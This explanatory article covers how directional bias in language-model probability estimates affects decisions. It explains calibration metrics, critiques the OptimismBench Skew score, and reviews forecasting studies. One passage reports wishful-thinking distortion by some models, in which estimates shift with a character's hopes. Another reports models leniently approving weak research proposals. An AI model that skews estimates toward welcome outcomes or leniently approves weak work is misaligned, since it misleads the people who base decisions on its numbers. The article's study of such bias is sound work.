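# How Biased Probability Estimates from AI Models Affect the Decisions Built on Them

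## Probability estimates and the decisions that use them

A manager describes a project to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, and asks for the project's chance of success. The model estimates 70%, and the manager funds the project because the company funds anything at 60% or more. The 60% is a decision threshold, the probability at or above which a person or program takes an action. Whether the manager chose well depends on how often projects that the model rates at 70% succeed. If 70 in 100 do, the manager can rely on the estimate, but if only 50 in 100 do, the company has funded a project below its own threshold. One such mistake might be bad luck, but if the model's estimates are generally too high, the mistake will recur on later projects and at other companies that use the same model.

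People have good reasons to ask AI models for probability estimates, which can be accurate, quick and cheap. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions such as who will win an election. On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and machine forecasts, the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, score 68.9 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking one commercial system whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and getting an answer of 7% after five minutes and $8 in credits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*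 (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which a group of language models estimates the probability of catastrophes. However, forecasts with a good average score can still be biased in one direction, especially on questions unlike those in the test.

### How a language model states a probability

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The "70" in the manager's answer is generated the same way as the rest of the text. The model may first reason at length or look up similar cases, and the number may well reflect that work, but nothing in this process ensures that the number matches how often such projects succeed.

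How confident a model appears depends heavily on how it is asked, at least in small models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, a label from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, which suggests that the three formats did not measure the same underlying belief. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On more than a quarter of those questions, the model passed when wrong answers lost points, although a model more than two-thirds sure would gain points on average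 by answering.

A model can also express a probability in words such as "likely" or "I am not very sure". Software cannot compare a word with a threshold, so somebody has to convert it to a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways: values that human readers assign to each expression, a mapping learned from a small sample, or a second language model that infers a score from the context. According to the same paper, the phrasing may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. Human readers also interpret each phrase as a range of values. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested. The average range for English was 23 points, wide enough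 to include values on both sides of a threshold.

The remaining method uses the token probabilities instead of the written answer. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, software can look up the probability of each letter before the model chooses and rescale the four to add up to one. For a longer answer, it can take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Such a score measures how likely the model is to produce a piece of text in a particular context, so it changes with the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the context. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

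On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the most trustworthy of the signals they compared and written numbers the least. But the manager will normally get the written number, because providers of the leading commercial models often do not expose token probabilities and few business questions are multiple-choice.

### Three kinds of pipeline

In an advisory pipeline, such as the one at the drug company Sanofi, the model's estimate goes to a person who decides. According to Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026), an AI application named Plai predicts each drug programme's costs, enrolment timelines and probability of success, and is part of every meeting that decides which molecules move forward. *Sanofi CEO* (Hudson, 2026), written while Hudson led the company, reports that the committee making these decisions begins its meetings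 with an AI agent's assessment of whether a drug should go on to the next trial phase. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither reports how the predictions compared with later results.

An automated gate removes the person from the ordinary case. It is a rule that lets software act, stop or call a person according to a model's estimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a gate in ChatGPT. A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the hours of activity and the age the user gave. If the estimate points to a minor, ChatGPT applies content restrictions automatically. It also defaults to the safer version when the estimate is unsure, and an adult can lift the restrictions with a selfie. OpenAI thus accepts that it will restrict some adults in order to miss fewer teenagers. That is a deliberate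 choice about where to act, which is a different thing from a lean in the estimate itself. (The estimate here comes from a specialised prediction model and not from a number that a chatbot wrote, but the rule would work the same way with either.)

A planning pipeline combines many estimates to choose or schedule a course of action. Sanofi's system also does this when it recommends which programmes across the portfolio to accelerate and which to halt, weighing likelihood of success alongside unmet need and competition. The effect of each estimate depends on how it compares with the others, so a programme rated at 40% can lose its budget because another is rated at 45%. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a more automated version, in which AI forecasters bet on hundreds of prediction markets every week.

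Each pipeline has at least one hand-off, where one stage passes its output to the next. The receiving stage may get only the probability estimate.

### Ten forecasts and their outcomes

The table below shows forecasts from two invented models, A and B, for the same ten invented projects. It also includes each project's actual chance of success, which nobody would know in practice.

| Project | Actual chance | Model A | Model B | Outcome |
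|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 85% | 85% | success |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 80% | success |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 75% | success |
| 4 | 60% | 85% | 85% | failure |
| 5 | 60% | 75% | 75% | failure |
| 6 | 40% | 65% | 25% | success |
| 7 | 40% | 55% | 15% | success |
| 8 | 40% | 65% | 25% | failure |
| 9 | 40% | 60% | 20% | failure |
| 10 | 40% | 55% | 15% | failure |

Every forecast from Model A is too high, by 20 points on average. A consistent lean of a model's probability estimates in one direction is called tilt. On the first five projects, the errors are 25, 20, 15, 25 and 15 points. Subtracting the average of 20 leaves +5, 0, −5, +5 and −5, which sum to zero. These remainders are noise, error that varies from estimate to estimate. Averaging over many forecasts removes the noise but not the tilt.

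The mean signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of successes, estimates the tilt without requiring the actual chances. Model A's forecasts average 70% and five of the ten projects succeeded, so its mean signed error is +20 points. Model B's forecasts average 50%, so its mean signed error is zero. With real data, ten outcomes would provide little evidence about the tilt, because if ten independent projects each had a 70% chance of success, five or fewer would still succeed about 15% of the time.

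Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, analysts group forecasts of similar value, find the absolute difference between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Analysts often use ten groups, but Model A's ten forecasts are only enough for two. Its five highest forecasts average 80%, and three of those five projects succeeded, a gap of 20 percentage points. Its five lowest average 60%, and two of those five projects succeeded, also a gap of 20 points. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

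Model B has the same ECE. Its upper five forecasts are identical to Model A's. Its lower five average 20%, but 40% of those projects succeeded, so the gap is again 20 points, in the other direction. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it can be the same for a model that is too high throughout and one that errs both ways. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) points out that an ECE of 5 could belong to an optimistic model, a pessimistic one or neither. With a threshold of 60%, the manager would fund eight of the ten projects using Model A's forecasts, but exactly the five that deserved funding using Model B's.

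When every group of predictions errs in the same direction, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the size of the mean signed error, however the predictions are grouped. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports on a model with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. Four ways of grouping its predictions all gave an ECE of 0.214, which is the difference between those two figures. The model's documentation listed nearly the same ECE but presented it as a concern about overconfidence, although the model was underconfident.

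The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Project 1 adds (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 to the sum, and project 4 adds (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. Both models score 0.282, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Model A's forecasts still contain information, since subtracting 20 points from each lowers its score to 0.242, better than the constant 50% forecast.

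*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Under one definition of completion, which 94% of the trials met, none of four language models beat a constant forecast, which gave every trial the same probability and scored 0.057 (lower is better). After the models' stated probabilities were recalibrated with a formula fitted to past outcomes, all four beat the constant forecast, with scores from 0.041 to 0.055.

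A uniform tilt does not change a model's discrimination, its ability to give higher probabilities to cases that happen than to cases that do not. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. Both invented models score 0.60. AUROC cannot detect a uniform tilt because adding the same amount to every forecast leaves their order unchanged.

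Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A forecaster who gives every project the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but of no use in choosing between projects. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this point back to work on weather and probability forecasting. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Stated confidence, after calibration, had about half the ECE of agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But it stayed close to the average and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

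### Three faults that pass for one another

"Overconfidence" often serves as the name for three separate faults, and evidence for one of them easily gets cited as evidence for another.

Model A has an optimistic tilt, meaning that its estimates of good outcomes are too high. Model B's estimates are too extreme, with no preference for success. It gives 80% where the true probability is 60%, and 20% where it is 40%. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes a finer calibration measure, but it can miss this difference. It splits calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, based on whichever outcome the model gives the higher probability. By that rule both invented models are purely overconfident, because Model A's 60% is also too high a probability for the outcome it favours. Telling them apart requires checking whether the errors favour the outcome people hope for.

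Language models often hedge their probabilities towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would still stand, although its written reasoning implied more than 99%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models gave less extreme probabilities than prediction markets did on most events, even where the market probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

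One remedy for hedging is to push every forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by √3. This turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that this adjustment made the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154, so it isn't safe to assume that every system hedges. Even a single model may hedge on some questions and not on others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. If the manager's 70% was already too high because of an optimistic tilt, correcting for hedging would make the error worse by raising the estimate to 81%.

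Overconfidence in an answer means overestimating the probability that the answer is right, which is different from overestimating the probability that a project will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models gave their chosen answers an average 88% probability of being correct, but were correct 79% of the time. This finding does not show how models estimate a project's chances, because a model could be too sure of its answers to trivia questions and still underestimate every start-up it assesses.

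The 9-point gap also cannot show whether the model gives its own work higher confidence or would be equally confident in anyone's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the model's answer as the user's. Confidence dropped for both correct and incorrect answers, and calibration improved. The experiment did not involve business plans, but the manager's situation is similar when the model that rates the project also wrote the proposal.

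## Measuring the direction of a model's bias

The mean signed error shows which way a model's estimates lean, but it can be calculated only after the outcomes are known. Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench to find the direction without outcomes. They ask a model about the same situation twice, once for the probability of success and once for the probability of failure, and compare the two answers. The method gives stable scores that differ clearly between models, but this does not establish that the scores measure optimism.

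### Sixty scenarios, two questions each

The benchmark consists of 60 short invented scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. Some regular customers would like that, but the owner has never run an online shop. One question asks how likely the online channel is to become profitable, and a separate question asks how likely it is not to. The model answers each with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%, and none of them has a correct answer. They put each question to a model five to ten times and dropped answers of exactly 50, which they counted as refusals. (Keeping those answers would have changed no score by more than 1.3 points.)

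If a model is consistent, its two probabilities add up to 100. Subtracting the failure estimate from 100 gives the chance of success that the failure estimate implies. The score, which Cho and Koshiyama call Skew, is the gap between that figure and the direct success estimate:

Skew = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

They call a model with a positive average optimistic and one with a negative average pessimistic. These are the results for all 16 models:

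| Model | Maker | Average Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
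| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

None of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. The small model has a higher score than the large ones at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but a lower one at Mistral.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all since released successors to the flagship models in this table. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The scores in the table may not carry over to a company's newer models, since the scores of Anthropic's three models already differ in sign.

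As a control, Cho and Koshiyama added 15 scenarios that state the probability outright, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of its applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the offset was zero. So the models can answer both questions consistently, and the discrepancy appears only when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

The scores were also stable when the experimenters changed the set-up. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, did not change the sign of any model's Skew. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or as a close friend moved the two tested models by less than 2 points, which counts against the idea that the models were flattering the user. Across 17 models and six languages, the standard deviation between models was 7.2 points, compared with 1.5 between languages for the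 same model. Adding a sentence about the situation had a much larger effect. A favourable one, such as a statement that the student had already solved several practice questions, raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Such a sentence is evidence, so these shifts are not in themselves a fault, and each model's Skew kept its sign.

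### What the score leaves out

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Without the brackets, the formula becomes:

Skew = success estimate + failure estimate − 100

The score therefore depends only on whether the two estimates add up to more or less than 100. It stays the same if they change places:

| Success estimate | Failure estimate | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | neutral |
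| 30 | 70 | 0 | neutral |
| 80 | 40 | +20 | optimistic |
| 40 | 80 | +20 | optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | pessimistic |

Suppose the true chance of success is 50%. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure is 20 points too optimistic, yet its Skew is zero. The invented Model A, which overestimated every project's chances by 20 points on average, would also have a Skew of zero if its failure estimates were too low by the same amount.

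The 70 and 15 in the last row come from the paper's abstract, which uses a start-up with those ratings to illustrate the distortion that ordinary scores miss. The formula classes the ratings as pessimistic, although most readers would see them as optimistic about the start-up. In a similar case in the appendix, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it, and Cho and Koshiyama describe the resulting score of −8 as a pessimistic response.

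A little algebra shows what is going on. Let *t* be the true chance of success in per cent and *b* the model's optimistic tilt, which raises the success estimate and lowers the failure estimate. Let *a* be its yes-bias, a tendency to give a high number to whichever outcome the question names. Then:

success estimate = *t* + *b* + *a*

failure estimate = (100 − *t*) − *b* + *a*

Adding the two and subtracting 100 cancels the tilt and leaves 2*a*, which reflects only the yes-bias. With real errors, the tilt may not cancel. If a model exaggerated the chance of success but judged the chance of failure correctly, its optimism would raise its Skew. But a model that exaggerated only the chance of failure, by the same amount, would get the same score.

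Yes-bias is a plausible explanation because other research has found it too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Daniel Braun in which models leaned towards "no" on English questions. The fourteen "optimistic" models could be overrating the probability of whatever event the question names, and the two "pessimistic" models could be underrating it.

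The appendix allows a partial check because it splits six models' scores into success and failure estimates. Averaging the success estimate with 100 minus the failure estimate cancels the yes-bias and leaves *t* + *b*. All six models judged the same scenarios, so the average of *t* should be about the same for each, and differences between models in this balanced estimate should come from tilt.

| Model | Average success estimate | Average failure estimate | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
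|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

(Some Skew values differ slightly from the main results because this breakdown comes from a pilot with five runs per question.)

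The balanced estimates span only 5 points, compared with 21 for the Skew scores. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are labeled "optimistic" although both rated failure as more likely than success, and their balanced estimates are slightly lower than that of the "pessimistic" Sonnet 4.6. Gaps of a point or so mean little here, because the breakdown has no confidence intervals and dropping the answers of 50 may have removed different scenarios for different models. The table also doesn't show whether any model is optimistic in absolute terms, since that depends on the true average chance of success. All six models would be too optimistic if it were 40% and too pessimistic if it were 60%.

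Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem. They describe GPT-5.4-mini's score as inflation of both estimates rather than optimism, and they call Skew a measure of internal coherence. But when they write that Sonnet 4.6 judges risks almost accurately and underestimates opportunities, they treat 50% as the right answer, although the questions have no right answer.

The labels can still support a claim about how wording affects a model's answers. A manager who asks GPT-5.4-mini for the chance of success gets 57% on average, while one who asks for the chance of failure and subtracts it from 100% gets 44%. With Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 43% and 51%. If the manager always asks about success, a model with a high Skew will usually give higher numbers than one with a low Skew. But if a risk officer asks these two models about failure, the "optimistic" GPT-5.4-mini gives the more alarming answer,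 56% against 49% for Sonnet 4.6.

The same problem affects the test of whether a warning helps. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as removing about a third of its Skew of +10. But the effect on Skew depends on which questions the mean covers. If it covers both the success and failure questions, Skew fell by twice as much as the mean, about 7 points. A mean of 49.5 would then imply a starting Skew of −1, which fits poorly with the reported +10. If the mean covers only the success questions, the effect on Skew also depends on how the failure estimates changed. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates, which could leave its Skew unchanged. The experiment therefore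 shows that GPT-5.4 reacted to the warning, but not whether it became less optimistic.

A more direct test of optimism keeps the event and the evidence the same and changes only whether the outcome is welcome. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) ran this test on four models in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*. They told each model that simulations put the probability of an event at, say, 50%, and varied how much its character wanted the event to happen. Only two models showed clear wishful thinking, both when playing a named character in a sports scenario. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put the probability of a football result at 66.5% when its character badly wanted it and 40% when the character dreaded it. In a second experiment, which involved drawing balls from an urn, three of ten models showed the effect once the prompt described the character as hopeful.

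All ten models date from early 2025 or before. The prompts also stated the probability, and OptimismBench found no offset in that situation either. So the experiment is good evidence that models don't distort a probability they are given, but it doesn't show whether they are biased when they form their own estimate, as the manager's model must. Nobody seems to have run the same test on scenarios without a stated probability.

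### The same model, a different question

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama replaced the probability questions with questions about recommendations and salience. They asked how strongly each model recommended taking an action and, separately, how strongly it recommended the alternative. For salience, they asked how significant the model considered the opportunities and the risks. They scored all the answers with the Skew formula. Six of the seven models had negative scores for recommendations, from −13 for GLM-4.5-Air to −70 for Llama 3.3-70B. All seven had positive scores for salience, from +16 to +42. GPT-5.4 scored +10 on probability, −37 on recommendation and +21 on salience. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models become cautious when they make recommendations but pay more attention to the upside when they weigh factors.

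The formula supports this even less well than it supports the probability labels. The probabilities of success and failure have to add up to 100 because exactly one of them will happen, but ratings of two recommendations need not. One scenario offers a choice between approving a plan for bike lanes and postponing it for further study, and a model could reasonably rate both low. Llama's −70 means that its two ratings added up to only about 30, so on average it was advising against both options. Likewise, a model that rates an opportunity and a risk at 70 each for significance scores +40 without favouring either. The change of sign shows that the numbers depend heavily on the question, but not that a model switched from hope to caution.

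On either reading, the pilot is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that downstream pipelines inherit the tilt by default. None of the experiments passed an estimate through a pipeline to a decision, and according to the paper's own discussion, the bias is not a single tilt that spreads evenly. The error passed to the next stage depends on whether the model was asked for a chance of success, a chance of failure or a recommendation, so two companies that use the same model could receive errors in opposite directions.

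Earlier work with real outcomes had already found that results depend on how a model gives its probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models descriptions of people from a US Census survey and asked about facts such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. They compared the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers with probabilities the models wrote as numbers. For models trained to follow instructions, the multiple-choice probabilities were far too extreme. The written numbers were much better calibrated, though slightly worse at telling the cases apart. Terranova and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their multiple-choice questions. The type of question may explain the difference, because probabilities near 0 or 1 are justified for facts a model has learned reliably, but not for a stranger's income.

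In an example from Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), GPT-4o was told that a bag held 98 blue and 99 red marbles and given a sentence to complete with the colour of the marble drawn. It put 99.7% of its probability on "red", although the true chance was about 50%. The newer GPT-5.2 always favoured the colour with more marbles, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the colour that came first in the prompt. A program that used these token probabilities as the chance of drawing each colour would be badly wrong, and the direction of the error would vary with the model and the wording.

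Verdicts bring yet another pattern. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals that they had extracted from machine-learning conference submissions, and asked whether the method of each was sound. They took the conference reviewers' soundness scores as the reference. On average the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had scored as weak. Seven of the models also appear in OptimismBench:

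| Model | Skew in OptimismBench | Weak proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.1 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 63% |

GPT-5.4 approved the fewest weak proposals despite its "optimistic" label, and the "pessimistic" Opus 4.6 approved twice as many. The reviewers had seen full papers with results, while the models saw only the plans, which may explain some of the disagreement. But when machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers rejected.

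The leniency also disappeared when Ho and colleagues told the models to rate a proposal as weak unless it was clearly strong. Approvals of weak proposals fell to 20% on average, but approvals of sound ones fell from 92% to 36%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

### Post-training as a source of bias

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for preferred answers. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat versions, which differ only in post-training. Post-training lowered Skew by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. The largest change was in Google's Gemma-2-2b, where Skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0, while in Mistral-Small-24B it fell by only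 2.8 points.

From this they conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias. But the sign changed in only six of the eleven pairs, and in one of those six the chat version ended up at −0.1. Pairs within a family are also not independent tests, since their makers probably used similar recipes. Some base models often failed to give a usable answer, too. The two largest Llama base models gave one about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model 11%. Still, shifts of this size are good evidence that post-training changes how models answer such questions. Given what Skew measures, this is evidence about consistency and yes-bias. Gemma's two estimates added up to about 82 before post-training and 136 after it, a large change that doesn't clearly show the model became more hopeful.

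Post-training also affects how extreme the probabilities are. On the Census questions, Cruz and colleagues found that base models gave multiple-choice probabilities that were too close to even, while instruction-tuned models gave ones that were too extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had models choose at random with specified probabilities. For OLMo 2, whose developers have published every training stage, the distance between the requested and actual distributions grew at each stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 in the final model, where 0 is a perfect match. This experiment tested the models' behaviour rather than their stated estimates, but it also points to post-training.

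Post-training is unlikely to be the only source of the bias. Some of the base models that Cho and Koshiyama tested already had large scores, from −33.7 for Llama-3.2-1B to +16.1 for two Qwen3 models, so the text that models learn from may also contribute.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Resolved forecasts avoid the main weakness of OptimismBench because they can be compared with what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models and calculated their mean signed errors. On average, all three overestimated the probability of "yes", GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but Spiro argues that this would have made the errors look smaller. The models also tended to be wrong on the same questions, with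 an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation is automatic, because all three models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome.

A lean towards "yes" is not necessarily optimism, because "yes" might mean a ceasefire or a war. Spiro did not sort the questions by which answer people would welcome.

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reported the same lean for a team of forecasting bots, which predicted events more often than they happened. These results may be out of date. A team of professional forecasters beat the bot team by 20 points in a head-to-head score in the second quarter of 2025, but in the spring of 2026 the difference was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance over 99 questions. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots now includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight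 to the status quo, which should counter a lean towards "yes". The analysis of the spring tournament doesn't report signed error, so it doesn't show whether the lean has gone.

The closest available test of the two "pessimistic" Claude models also doesn't show the direction of their bias. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on questions from Polymarket. On events that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the models' Brier scores were 0.189 and 0.192, slightly better than the roughly 0.22 from always forecasting the average rate. Brier scores don't show whether forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they measure only the size of the errors.

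Results on scientific questions differ from Spiro's. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. On the yes-or-no questions, always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, and all six models scored lower. When asked when an advance would appear, all six gave dates that were too late on average, by between 5 months (Llama 3.3) and 36 months (GPT-4o). These late dates may not reflect pessimism about progress, because the questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. Advances that took longer than expected are therefore missing, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to give dates that were too late.

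*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also found that models gave systematically low probabilities when judging hypotheses from scientific evidence, although they could distinguish stronger cases from weaker ones to some extent. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing the cases.

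Lee and colleagues used simulated worlds to overcome the shortage of outcomes. They paused a simulation, gave 24 models a written report on its state, and then ran the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random events. The share of runs in which something happens is a close estimate of its true probability, and no such estimate is available for real-world questions. In Micropolis, a city-building game, every model overestimated the probability of rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, against a true average of 1.5%, and more capable models overestimated less. The size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked for the forecasts.

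Some of that overestimation is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues selected these events because they were rare in the full simulation, while the models saw only a summary. An event can look fairly likely from the summary and still be rare, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would overestimate the probability of these events on average. A forecast based on how often such events happened in other simulated cities is a fairer baseline, and 16 of the 24 models did better than it.

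Lee and colleagues had the true probabilities, but they did not find one direction of error that held for a model in every simulated world. For events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, some models' estimates were too high in Micropolis and others' were too low. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, all 24 models' estimates were too low.

The models also forecast quantities in FreeCiv, giving for each a value that the outcome should exceed at most a quarter of the time. In the longest-range forecasts, outcomes exceeded this value 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the value 82% of the time. The forecasts were too low in both cases, which is pessimistic about a civilisation's growth but optimistic about an epidemic.

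## How a biased probability changes a single decision

A biased estimate changes a single decision only if the bias moves the estimate across the decision threshold. A manager who funds every project rated at 60% or more will fund one rated at 95% whether its true chance of success is 95% or 75%. The harm from a bias therefore depends on where the threshold is, how many cases are close to it and how harmful a wrong decision is in those cases.

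### The threshold rule

Suppose that protection against some event costs C, and that the event causes a loss L if nobody has taken protection. The user pays C whether or not the event happens. Without protection the average loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

act when p > C / L

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold is 10/50 = 0.20. (This assumes that protection always works and that the user cares only about average cost. Someone whom the loss would ruin should count it as more than 50, which lowers the threshold.)

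Suppose a model estimates a risk at 0.15 when the true risk is 0.25. The user doesn't buy protection, since 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.2, and loses 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 on average. Protection would have cost 10, so the error costs 2.5 on average. In general, the average cost of a wrong decision is the loss from an unprotected event (L, here 50) times the distance between the true risk and the threshold.

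A project that costs 60 and returns 100 if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails, is worth funding if its chance of success is above 60%. If a model estimates that chance at 70% but the true chance is 50%, a manager who relies on the estimate will fund the project and lose 10 on average, because the average return is only 50.

### The cost of a constant tilt

The next table shows what happens to seven cases when every stated risk is 0.10 too low.

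| True risk | Stated risk | Action | Average loss without protection | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | none | 5 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.08 | none | 9 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.12 | none | 11 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | none | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.28 | 0.18 | none | 14 | 4 |
| 0.32 | 0.22 | protect | 16 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | protect | 30 | 0 |

The bias leads to the wrong decision only when the true risk is between 0.20 and 0.30. Below that range, doing nothing is right anyway, and above it, the stated risk still exceeds the threshold for protecting. Within the range, the expected loss added by the wrong decision rises from zero at 0.20, where protection is barely worthwhile, to almost 5 at 0.30.

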